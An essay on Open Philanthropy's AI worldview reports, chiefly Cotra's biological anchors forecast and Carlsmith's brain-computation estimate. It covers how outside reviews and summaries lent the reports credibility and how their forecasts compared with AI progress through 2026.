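# Open Philanthropy's Worldview Reports on AI Risk and the Expert Reviews That Vouched for Them

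## Open Philanthropy's worldview reports and the ways research earns trust

Open Philanthropy's worldview reports are long studies that the American grantmaker asked members of its staff to write on broad questions that determine where its money goes. The best-known ones came out between 2020 and 2023 and concern when advanced artificial intelligence might arrive, whether it could make the world economy grow explosively, and whether AI systems that seek power could end human control. The funder and the authors put these reports online without first publishing them in an academic journal, sought comments from outside experts, and in several cases published those comments.

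Few readers can check work like this themselves. A forecast of AI progress may draw on neuroscience, computer hardware and economic history, and someone who knows one of those subjects well is usually a layman in the others. Such readers need certification, meaning anything that gives people a reason to trust work they cannot check. The standard form of certification in universities is peer review by a journal, but the worldview reports relied on other forms.

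### The funder

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, led Open Philanthropy for most of the years in which the reports appeared and left in April 2024.

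On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. For a decade it had mostly advised one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and it now wanted to advise many donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had by then helped the couple give away more than $4 billion to causes including malaria, farm animal welfare, housing policy and AI.

Open Philanthropy is by far the largest donor in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter, Campos and Schiff call it the sector's main grantmaker and put its grants there at $330 million by 2023. Figures for 2025 are rougher. A table in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, compiled in 2026 largely from public information, lists Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, at about $400 million and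 the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, at $60 million. Coefficient Giving's share of the table's total is somewhat over 70 per cent. The table may count some money twice, and it leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams.

That share may soon fall. The same table lists Coefficient Giving at $1 billion for 2026, which would be only a little over half of the total, because other donors expect their giving to grow faster. Even the $1 billion looks doubtful, since the chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

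In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Open Philanthropy staff wrote that the organisation and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and invited other donors to correct Open Philanthropy's blind spots. If one funder pays for most of a field's work, its mistaken beliefs about the world are likely to shape what the whole field studies.

### Why a grantmaker wanted its own answers

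Coefficient Giving's staff compare causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little money it already attracts) and tractability (how much good additional money would do). Health statistics largely settle the importance of malaria, but there are no comparable statistics for AI catastrophe. A donor who thinks dangerous AI could be fifteen years off has good reason to fund safety research now, while one who thinks it is two centuries off would probably do better to buy bed nets.

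Open Philanthropy took a position on this before defending it at length. In 2016 Karnofsky published a piece arguing that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was above 10 per cent. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk partly because of views like this one.

Three years later Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, announced a new line of work called "worldview investigations". Staff would identify debatable views that played a key role in the choice of causes, examine the arguments on both sides, and write them up. His example was the 2036 claim. He wanted the write-ups partly to clarify the funder's own thinking and partly to make that thinking easier for outsiders to criticize. He wrote that it would be a major benefit if the funder changed its mind, or if people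 who disagreed changed theirs.

The answers affected much more than the AI budget. At the time, Open Philanthropy thought it reasonably likely that more than half of all its capital would go to "long-termist" giving, which aims to improve civilisation's long-run prospects. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky called the worldview investigations crucial for dividing money between long-termist and nearer-term causes and for ranking the long-termist causes.

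Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI shows how much a single decision can depend on such beliefs. Campos and Schiff report that critics within the AI safety community think the money helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and so increased the danger. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. The two sides disagree partly about what OpenAI would have done without the grant. But someone who expects powerful AI to be both distant and easy to control has little reason to mind a small acceleration.

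### The reports and their authors

Karnofsky had left open who would write the reports, mentioning contractors and grantees as possibilities, but the main AI reports came from employees. Nick Beckstead, then a senior member of staff, led the work at the start, and Karnofsky made it a priority for the research analysts Open Philanthropy had just hired. Managers set the questions in broad terms. Karnofsky wrote of the analysts' "assignments" and of hiring Tom Davidson specifically for this work. According to a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, excerpted on the index page *Open Philanthropy Project*, the organisation also asked Ajeya Cotra to write her report on when human-level AI would arrive.

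The work went slowly. By the end of 2019 the team had dropped its other questions about AI risk to concentrate on whether transformative AI was reasonably likely to arrive within a couple of decades. The questions drew on several fields, and no single field's methods suited them. Analysts had to learn large literatures in which, in Karnofsky's words, "they will never be truly expert", and spent much of their time getting feedback from people who were. It is hard to say which journal would have suited the results. The AI risk field also had few credentials of its own. Campos and Schiff note that it grew up without university programmes or an established curriculum, and that it shared much of its research on forums without formal peer review.

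In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky listed four finished reports and promised at least two more on AI.

| Author | Date | Report | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Carlsmith | September 2020 | *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* | How fast must a computer be to do what a brain does? |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020, as a draft | *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* | When will it become affordable to train a transformative AI system? |
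| David Roodman | 2020 | A report modelling past and future economic growth | What does the long history of world output suggest about its future? |
| Tom Davidson | March 2021 | *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* | How soon should one expect human-level AI, going by the record of other technologies? |
| Tom Davidson | 2021 | *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* | Could AI push the growth of world output above 30 per cent a year? |
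| Joseph Carlsmith | 2021, with a shorter version in 2023 | The report on power-seeking AI | How likely are AI systems that seek power to cause a catastrophe by 2070? |
| Tom Davidson | 2023 | *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* | Once AI can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, how long until it can do all of them? |

The reports are long. Cotra's draft runs to 169 pages. Open Philanthropy had called it "informal", and Alexander joked that the word hardly fit a document that long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

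In the introduction to *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, an October 2024 reading list, Open Philanthropy said that it had no institutional view on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagree. So Cotra's and Carlsmith's conclusions are their own, even though their employer commissioned the work and had money at stake in the answers. A finished report also did not lead automatically to grants. In the letter reporting that Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith had left in 2025, Berger remarked on the large gap between a good theoretical paper and an actual funding plan.

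### Reasoning transparency

Open Philanthropy had a norm for writing of this kind, which it called reasoning transparency. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher there, explained it in a guide for authors. He wrote that readers of any analysis want to know how much to change their minds in response, so authors should open with a summary that links to the fuller arguments, point out which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

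The last of these is the most distinctive. An author can express confidence with a word such as "plausible", or with a number if the claim matters enough. One of Muehlhauser's examples is the funder's own premise that transformative AI had a probability of at least 10 per cent "with moderate robustness", and at least 1 per cent "with high robustness", of arriving within twenty years. He also lists about eighteen kinds of support for a claim, from careful study of research the author feels qualified to assess, through skimming research the author feels only weakly able to assess, to a vague impression from conversations. In a report on insomnia treatments he told readers that his cost estimates came from vague memories of things people had said to him and could be off by a factor of ten. In a report on consciousness he listed the philosophical positions he had held before starting, and warned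 that his growing conviction might be confirmation bias.

Muehlhauser grants that scientific papers serve some of the same purposes through methods sections, open data, pre-registration and conflict-of-interest statements. But he complains that they seldom report how confident their authors are in each claim, and may cite a whole book without a page number. Full disclosure also has drawbacks. GiveWell's review of one malaria charity has 125 endnotes, and he thought most analysts should not go that far. Open Philanthropy took a similar position on its own work in *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, which favoured discussing research and mistakes in public but gave up the aim of explaining every decision nearly in full.

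Under this norm, a reader learns how sure the author is and why, but not whether that confidence is justified. An analyst who has misread the neuroscience will honestly report 70 per cent confidence in the misreading. A reader who does not know the neuroscience cannot tell, so someone else who knows the field has to check.

### How journal peer review works

Academic journals have an established procedure for having research checked by someone other than its author. The author sends a manuscript to the journal, where an editor, normally a working academic in the same field, reads it. Editors reject many papers at this point without consulting anyone, which academics call a desk rejection. If the paper seems promising, the editor asks specialists, usually two or three, to referee it. Authors can often suggest referees or ask the editor to avoid someone, but the editor chooses. Referees generally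 work unpaid, and journals expect them to decline if they have a close tie to the author or a stake in the result.

At most journals, authors never learn who refereed their papers. Many journals in philosophy and the social sciences also hide the author's name from the referees, though a referee can often find it by searching for the title online. Anonymity lets a junior scholar tell a famous one that the central argument fails, but it also protects referees who are careless or have a grudge.

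Each referee writes a report, from a paragraph to many pages long, that lists faults and ends with a recommendation. The editor weighs the recommendations but need not follow them. Editors rarely accept a paper outright at this stage, and a favorable decision is usually an invitation to revise. The author then changes the paper and writes a letter answering the criticisms point by point, and the editor often sends both back to the same referees. This can go on for several rounds and, especially in economics, for more than a year. Referees read closely but seldom rerun an analysis or collect new data, and studies of how many errors they catch have given mixed results.

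At the end, the editor accepts or rejects the paper. An author whose paper is rejected can submit it to another journal or post it online. University presses treat book manuscripts in much the same way. Most journals keep the reviewers' reports private, though some now publish them, so readers usually see only the finished article and the journal's name.

### Four jobs of a review

"Getting reviewed" covers at least four different things, though people tend to speak of it as one. A given review may do some of them well and others not at all.

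Review can improve the text when a reviewer finds a mistake, a missing objection or an unclear definition and the author fixes it. This can happen in private, and the reviewer needs no power. It happens even with papers that an editor later rejects. The evidence for it is what changed between drafts.

*Deciding whether the work appears.* Someone other than the author must be able to refuse publication. At a journal, that person is the editor. Harsh referee reports make little difference if the paper will come out in the same place regardless.

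*Signalling quality to outsiders.* Review can show civil servants or journalists who cannot follow an argument that competent people examined it. For this purpose, the names of the reviewers or journal and outsiders' beliefs about how the reviewers were chosen matter more than the reviewers' comments. Readers may mistake "reviewed by" for "endorsed by", or ignore sound work because no journal published it.

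Published reviews put expert disagreement on record. Readers can see when one expert accepts the argument and another thinks a particular step is badly wrong, which a single verdict would not show. Confidential reports don't give readers this information, however sharp they are. Some journals print critical comments with the author's reply, but usually after publication and from people who were not referees.

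Journal review is a useful signal largely because journals can reject papers. In solicited review, by contrast, the publisher of a report picks people to assess a draft, and can name them and print their objections in full next to the author's answers. Open Philanthropy did this with Davidson's report on explosive growth, where an appendix links to reviews by several economists and to his exchanges with the sceptical ones.

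## The brain-computation and biological anchors reports of 2020

In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, two analysts at Open Philanthropy, tried to use the human brain to estimate when transformative AI might arrive. The brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so the amount of computation it does may indicate how much a machine would need. Carlsmith estimated how much computation the brain does, and Cotra used his figure to estimate when somebody could afford to train a machine of roughly comparable ability. Her "biological anchors" are estimates of computation in nature that stand in for the unknown amount of computation needed to train transformative AI.

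Both of them measured computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding two numbers.

### How much computing a brain does

Carlsmith asked how fast a computer would have to be to run the brain's "software" at human speed, if the software were available. He concluded that it would probably need between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second, a ten-thousandfold range, as Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

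The argument for a middle estimate rests mostly on counting synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other. The brain has about 10^15 of them, and each passes on a signal about once a second. A machine could probably imitate what happens at a synapse with about one FLOP per signal, which gives about 10^15 FLOP per second for the whole brain.

An obvious objection is that the count leaves out a lot of computing inside nerve cells. Cotra explained the reply to Daniel Filan in a 2021 podcast interview on AI risk. The brain has about a thousand times fewer nerve cells than synapses, so the activity inside a cell would have to require more than a thousand times as much computation as a signal at a synapse before it dominated the total. Carlsmith considered many places where extra computation might occur and thought most of them implausible. Cotra admitted that people who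 find the brain too mysterious for this kind of estimate would not be persuaded.

Carlsmith interviewed outside experts, and Open Philanthropy published notes of the conversations. The experts did some of a referee's work, since they could tell him that he had misunderstood a mechanism before he based a number on it. But they also supplied part of the evidence. According to Alexander, one reason for Carlsmith's range is that most experts gave figures inside it. A neuroscientist who tells Carlsmith how nerve cells process signals has vouched only for that explanation, and may still think his final range is wrong or that FLOP are a silly unit for brains.

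Published interview notes let readers check whether an author has represented an expert fairly. But Carlsmith chose whom to interview and what to ask, and none of the people he interviewed could have stopped the report. Cotra told Filan that she was generally happy to use Carlsmith's conclusions, so anyone who relied on her forecast also relied on Carlsmith's reading of what the experts told him.

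### Cotra's six anchors

In the 1990s, writers such as Ray Kurzweil tended to predict that a computer as powerful as a brain would become cheap sometime between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought that they had left out most of the computation required. A brain-sized computer still needs a program that makes it intelligent, and in modern AI the search for that program, which researchers call training, takes vastly more computation than running it.

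She therefore asked in what year some project could afford the computation to train a "transformative model", meaning a single AI system that, once copied and put to work everywhere, would make the economy grow about ten times faster. World output would then double about every two and a half years, instead of about every 25.

Nobody knows how much computation such training needs, so Cotra considered six ways to estimate it from biology. The table lists each one's median requirement and the weight she gave it, as the research group Epoch AI summarised them in 2022.

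| Anchor | What it assumes training will cost | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a roughly brain-sized network on tasks that give feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
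| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | Training a system with brain-like speed but only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90 per cent. Cotra kept the other 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor is much too low. (Alexander's summary swaps the figures for two of the network anchors, with 20 per cent on the short horizon and 15 on the long. Either way the three together get 65.)

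The horizon is the amount of experience a system needs before it can tell whether a change to itself was an improvement. A slot machine player sees the result in a second, while someone who founds a company may wait ten years. Cotra did not claim to know the horizon for transformative AI, and Epoch AI reports that she called it the largest source of uncertainty in the model. The horizon depends heavily on whether a system can learn a long task in pieces. If writing a good book mostly requires writing good sentences, for example, short-horizon training might be enough.

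The evolution anchor is the strangest. Alexander calculates it by multiplying the 10^16 seconds since the first animals with neurons by 10^20 animals alive at any moment and 10^5 FLOP per second for each animal. This treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes are so numerous that other animals barely affect the total. The lifetime anchor, by contrast, is too low. Multiplying 10^15 FLOP per second by 10^9 seconds of growing up gives only 10^24 FLOP, barely more than it took to train GPT-3, the largest language model OpenAI had built by 2020, which was plainly not transformative. Cotra adjusted that anchor upwards by several orders of magnitude and still gave it little weight.

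Cotra told Filan that the model's estimates of the computation needed span about 22 orders of magnitude. A range that wide is almost uninformative on its own, so she combined it with three exponential trends to produce a forecast. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a ceiling that depended on the anchor. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's output.

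### One anchor in numbers

The medium-horizon network carries the most weight. Its sum goes as follows, with the rounder figures in Alexander's summary.

1. Start from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra took off about one order of magnitude because a transformative model need not match a brain in everything. She added about two because engineers usually do worse than nature, as a comparison of cameras with eyes suggests. That leaves 10^16.
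2. A neural network stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters. If running the network takes about 10 FLOP for each parameter, it has 10^15 of them. GPT-3 had about 10^11.
3. From patterns in past AI projects, training a network of that size takes about 10^30 FLOP at the shortest horizon and a thousand times more at the medium one, which is 10^33.
4. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. The training run would have cost $10^16, or ten quadrillion dollars, far more than anybody has.
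5. By 2040, twenty years of halving every two and a half years makes eight halvings from algorithms and another eight from cheaper computation. Together they divide the cost by about 65,000, to roughly $150 billion.
6. Spending that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years reaches about $180 billion in 2040.

The two lines cross just before 2040, and on this anchor someone could then train a transformative model. Epoch AI's median for the same anchor, 3 × 10^34, is thirty times higher, but this delays the crossing by only four or five years because the trends are exponential. An error in the trends' growth rates would shift the date far more.

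The model's average over all the anchors was about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Open Philanthropy's managers cared most about the early part of the distribution. Cotra put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at roughly 15 per cent, which supported the claim of "at least 10 per cent" that Holden Karnofsky had published in 2016. She told Filan that Open Philanthropy had been provisionally betting on such a view before she did the work. If she had found no plausible way for transformative AI to arrive in the next thirty years, it would have moved towards slower projects, such as working with high-school students, and asked less of today's AI researchers.

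### A draft and its reviews

Cotra did most of the work on the biological anchors report between about May 2019 and July 2020 (Cotra 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*). After an internal review, she put the report in a public Google Drive folder and announced it on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that she had not fully incorporated recent feedback. She asked people not to share the key graphics on social media, partly because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" and partly because the report might contain errors.

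She also gave readers better means to challenge her estimates than most journal referees get. The model came as a program and a spreadsheet in which anyone could change the weights or trends and get a new date. A forecasting platform let readers see other people's guesses for individual inputs.

The draft came with a public folder of reviews. One reviewer was David Roodman, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2020 report on the long history of economic growth. He read an early version in April 2020 and objected that Cotra had combined the anchors by averaging their probability distributions. He pointed out that the anchors contradict one another, because each is meant to estimate the same quantity. When two uncertain instruments measure the same thing, the standard Bayesian procedure is to multiply their distributions and rescale the result.

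The choice between averaging and multiplying the anchors' distributions can matter a great deal. If the lifetime anchor is centered on 10^28 FLOP and the evolution anchor on 10^41, with the same modest spread, averaging gives two separate humps, one around each figure. Multiplying gives a single hump at about 3 × 10^34, a region that is nearly impossible under either anchor alone. Roodman admitted that this looks odd, but explained that the product finds the least unlikely value given the evidence from all the anchors.

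Readers who later discussed the review mostly sided with Cotra. They took the anchors to be rival hypotheses about what the first transformative system will look like, and a person who gives one hypothesis a 5 per cent chance and another a 10 per cent chance should average them. That seems right for the three neural-network anchors, since a system cannot have both a short and a long horizon. It seems less right for the lifetime and evolution anchors, which describe two parts of one process, since evolution designed the brain and childhood then trained it. Roodman proposed modelling both together, with training a single network corresponding to a childhood and researchers' search through many designs corresponding to evolution.

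The version Cotra released five months later still averaged the anchors, so Roodman's review changed nothing on its main point. According to the links collected under *Draft report on AI timelines*, the addition of his review to the public folder was announced in September 2022, and an external review by Jennifer Lin was announced that November. The draft had been circulating for two years by then, so these reviews cannot have been what persuaded its early readers.

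### Yudkowsky's attack

The most prominent criticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Open Philanthropy had not asked for a review. Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and had been warning about AI longer than almost anybody, published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* in December 2021. He wrote it as a fictional dialogue with younger versions of himself and a character named OpenPhil.

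Yudkowsky began with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI for 2010 by estimating when computers would match the brain's computing power. Moravec's hardware forecast was almost exactly right, since computers reached his target in 2008, but nobody had human-level AI in 2010. Cotra could answer that Moravec did not account for training. Yudkowsky's objection was more basic, because a brain and a machine may use computation so differently that we can't infer how much one needs from how much the other uses. He noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts.

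Yudkowsky also criticized the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every two or three years, then a researcher in 2021 using the methods of 2006 should have been able to reproduce anything in modern AI with about fifty times the computing power that modern methods need. But the methods of 2006 could not play Go at a professional level with fifty times the computation, or probably with any amount. He expected human-level AI to come from a method that nobody yet knew.

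Finally, he argued that the date itself was suspicious. According to a joke known as Platt's law, every forecast puts powerful AI thirty years away, and Cotra's 2020 report had estimated about 2050.

Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that comments under the essay were "pretty negative", even though Yudkowsky had founded the site where it appeared. Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to Open Philanthropy and to Yudkowsky's own institute, argued that computation had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. He also argued that researchers tend to find new methods once they have enough hardware to test them. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that more computation helps every algorithm within some range, and that a new algorithm mainly helps by extending that range.

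Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, used chess to compare progress in hardware and software. Modern software would have let a team win the 1995 world computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold. By that measure, hardware matters more. But he added that software matters more for reaching the chess strength of 2015, because nobody can scale the old programs up that far.

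### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky replied on 23 December 2021, mostly arguing that Yudkowsky had misread the model's purpose. He saw the model as setting a soft upper limit on the date of transformative AI, not pinpointing it. Training one enormous network by brute force is crude and expensive, he argued, and by the time somebody can afford it, somebody will probably have built transformative AI that way or found a cheaper way. An unforeseen breakthrough would bring the date forward but leave that limit in place. Cotra had made the same argument in the report.

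But she had also written that she was treating the output as a rough central estimate. Other considerations pointed the other way, such as the time companies would need to gather data, test systems and satisfy regulators, and she judged that the two sets roughly cancelled out. Someone who saw only "50 per cent by 2050" could hardly guess that it was an upper bound she had judged to be a reasonable central estimate.

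Karnofsky also answered the point about watts. He wrote that he would take a forecast based on electricity seriously if AI had steadily improved as its power use rose, if insect-like abilities had appeared at roughly the power an insect uses, and if no better measure were available. Computation does have something like this record. On Platt's law, he thought "a few decades away" had been a reasonable forecast for the past few decades. The report did not force anybody towards thirty years, since his own median was about forty and he knew people who had read the same analysis and expected transformative AI within fifteen.

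He conceded that the biological anchors give people no reason to change their view if they expect AI soon for reasons unrelated to brains. A soft upper bound is an argument against the view that AI is centuries off. That suited a funder trying to persuade sceptics, but the report did not really answer Yudkowsky, who expected AI well before 2050.

Yudkowsky had already disputed the upper bound, which holds only if the brute-force route works at all. He doubted that it did, and guessed that a scaled-up copy of the GPT design of the time would level off at about what one would expect from GPT-4. Nobody has tested exactly that, because companies have since changed their training methods, but they have kept the design and their systems have improved far beyond that level. Events have favoured Cotra and Karnofsky on this point.

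### Alexander's verdict in 2022

Alexander's February 2022 essay probably introduced many people without technical training to the dispute. He tried the spreadsheet himself, giving more weight to the lifetime anchor, cutting the ceiling on spending to a tenth, lowering economic growth, slowing the fall in computing prices and speeding up progress in algorithms. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This small shift offers limited reassurance about the model, because he changed several inputs at once in opposite directions, and the total doesn't show how much the faster algorithms alone would have moved the median.

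He worried that the forecasts agreed too neatly. Four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, the median on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was 2052, and a survey of 352 AI researchers had given 2062. He thought that either many methods were converging on the truth or everybody was adjusting their assumptions until the answer sounded sensible. He compared Cotra to a Victorian who notices that the Moon travels through space and extrapolates the length of ships until they are as big as the Moon, a method that, with a little fudging, also gives 2052.

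Shulman's argument and a table comparing human inventions with natural ones eventually persuaded him that the method was informative. He awarded the report "the coveted honor" of changing his mind by an amount other than zero. The change was small because the report's forecast was close to what he already believed. When a forecast agrees with the conventional wisdom, it is hard to tell whether readers trust it for its argument or its conclusion.

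### The forecast's record

Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by August 2022, less than two years after she released the draft. The expected wait had dropped from thirty years to eighteen. By 2026 even 2040 was among the later dates in the debate. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, gives the usual range as the late 2020s to the 2040s.

To find where the model had gone wrong, Alexander relied on John Crox, who in 2025 had compared Cotra's trends, and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 successor model, with data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020. Cotra and Davidson had come close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, which was impressive because a billion-dollar training run sounded absurd to most people in 2020. They made a smaller mistake in ignoring that companies would let training runs go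 on for longer. The big mistake was about algorithms, which Cotra had expected to become about 30 per cent more efficient a year, when their efficiency had in fact about tripled annually. All the trends together had multiplied the effective computation behind the best systems by 10.7 a year, while the two models had expected about 3.6.

Over five years, the algorithm error alone comes to a factor of about 65. In the worked example, if algorithms triple in efficiency every year and Cotra's other assumptions stay the same, the medium-horizon crossing moves from just before 2040 to about 2030. This ignores her limits on algorithmic progress, which might apply by then. Crox also got 2030 when he put the new numbers into Davidson's model. *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) put full automation of the economy at around 2030, after finding that the inputs to AI had grown five times faster than Davidson's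 model assumed. These results all draw on Epoch AI's measurements, so they are not independent.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that newer methods halved the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years, because researchers could aim directly at a narrow image benchmark but not at transformative AI. Even the unadjusted rate, an efficiency gain of about 70 per cent a year, was too slow. AlexNet's score was an easy target by 2019, and later research found that progress on an easy, old target can be ten times slower than progress on a hard one. Christiano's chess comparison had shown the same asymmetry in 2021, when old programs looked reasonably efficient at reaching the 1995 standard but hopelessly inefficient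 at reaching the 2015 standard. Nobody in the exchange seems to have applied this to Cotra's estimate.

Cotra's report states that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Open Philanthropy asked its authors for this kind of reasoning transparency, and it let readers see where the forecast was weakest. Most critics still focused on the report's assumptions about nematodes. A blogger called Nostalgebraist mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms, but only as an aside to a complaint that the model simply assumed hardware would keep getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research, who had two more years of data, expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. He also criticised her for entering the trends as single fixed values, which made the model overconfident.

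In 2026 a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, found another problem with the report, in Cotra's estimate that AI algorithms were about two and a half orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. She had based this estimate partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that these comparisons provide almost no information about AI in 2020 specifically, and would have given almost the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Alexander, who had written two long essays about the report, asked in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* whether everybody had missed this.

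Alexander concluded that Cotra had got nearly everything right except one parameter. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply from the same month, disagrees, arguing that a chain of rough guesses works only if each guess is roughly right. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two produce an answer off by a factor of four or five, which is fine. But if one guess has no connection to reality, neither does the answer, and averaging several such chains doesn't help. The reply also argues that seriously counting the computation of nematodes gives readers a reason to doubt Cotra's other anchors. It concludes that Cotra's date was wrong and Yudkowsky's earlier date was better.

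Commenters under the reply went further. One compared the report to an expensive engineering job whose whole value lies in knowing where to put a single chalk mark, and thought the report's 169 pages of modelling were no evidence of that knowledge. Another had once had to estimate the future market for carbon fibre in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave him answers more than a thousandfold apart, so he persuaded his bosses to publish no figure, and he thought Cotra should have done the same.

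Both sides claim more than the evidence allows. Cotra's model estimated how fast effective computation would grow and how much of it transformative AI would need. Growth has been much faster than the model forecast, but the anchors remain untested because nobody has trained an undisputed transformative model. The reply cites an estimate of more than 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, one of OpenAI's larger training runs, though this figure deserves some caution because it comes from a chatbot's summary of Epoch AI's work. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year for five years, that is equivalent to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms, which is roughly the lifetime anchor but still about four thousand times short of the short-horizon anchor. If transformative AI arrives in the next few years, the low anchors will look good and the evolution anchor will look as silly as its critics say.

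Alexander thinks the anchor with Cotra's shortest horizon has already failed, because AI systems can now do most tasks that take a person seconds and many that take hours. Since he wrote, METR, a group that tests AI systems, has put one model's limit at 16 hours or more in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. But METR's horizon is the length of a job that a system can finish, while Cotra's is the amount of experience a system needs during training to learn whether it is improving. A system trained on short tasks might well finish long ones, so METR's results are not enough to determine which of her three horizons was right.

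### How a draft became a standard reference

Cotra never replaced the draft with a final version. In 2022 Epoch AI described it as more than 200 pages long with its appendices and "still just a draft", though people had already used its results in AI governance work. Epoch AI's staff thought that few people had read it in full. More than a hundred later posts, some from 2026, link to the LessWrong announcement, including annual research reviews, an introductory AI safety course and an announcement of an AI essay prize. Davidson drew on the forecast for his 2021 report on explosive growth.

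The draft reached this position for several reasons, and formal review contributed little. It had almost no competition. Cotra told Filan that little public work existed beyond the forecasts of Kurzweil's generation, and that people tended to say human-level AI was either due any day or seventy years off. Her report gave them reasons to assign probability to the years in between.

People could also adopt the report's framework without agreeing with its conclusions. One reader of *Draft report on AI timelines* called it the best thing anyone had written on the subject and compared it to a climate model, but thought Cotra's estimate of the computation needed was substantially too high. He valued the framework because anybody could put in different numbers, and he wanted every discussion of AI timelines to begin there. When Davidson published his own model in 2023, a commenter under *What a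 compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* said it did for the speed of AI progress what Cotra's report had done for its timing. This kind of reputation shows an outsider that specialists found the report useful, but most of them could still have thought its estimates were wrong.

Summaries brought Cotra's report to more readers. Someone else copied her announcement to the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2020, with her permission, and Rohin Shah covered the report in his AI alignment newsletter within weeks of its release. In August 2021 Karnofsky, who was then running the organisation that had paid for the report, published a version for laypeople on his blog, Cold Takes. His *Forecasting Transformative AI* calls Cotra's forecast the most informative he had found, with some caveats. Epoch AI published a summary with diagrams in 2022.

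Each summary was easier to read than the report and included fewer of its warnings. Alexander's first essay includes the dates and the spreadsheet but omits Cotra's admission that she had hardly looked into algorithms. He quoted that passage at length four years later, when he wanted to know what had gone wrong.

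## The explosive growth report of 2021 and its economist reviewers

Cotra's forecast gave roughly even odds that by 2050 AI would be able to make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now. Economists who project world output to 2100 expect no such acceleration. If their projections are sound, her dates are wrong, however accurate her FLOP estimates are.

Holden Karnofsky prompted Tom Davidson, another analyst at Open Philanthropy, to examine whether economics gives strong reasons to dismiss Cotra's estimates. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year, and concluded that it is plausible by 2100 but far from certain. Davidson thought stagnation at least as likely, and gave a probability of about 40 per cent to growth slowing to the bottom of its recent range or below.

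### The forecasts he had to answer

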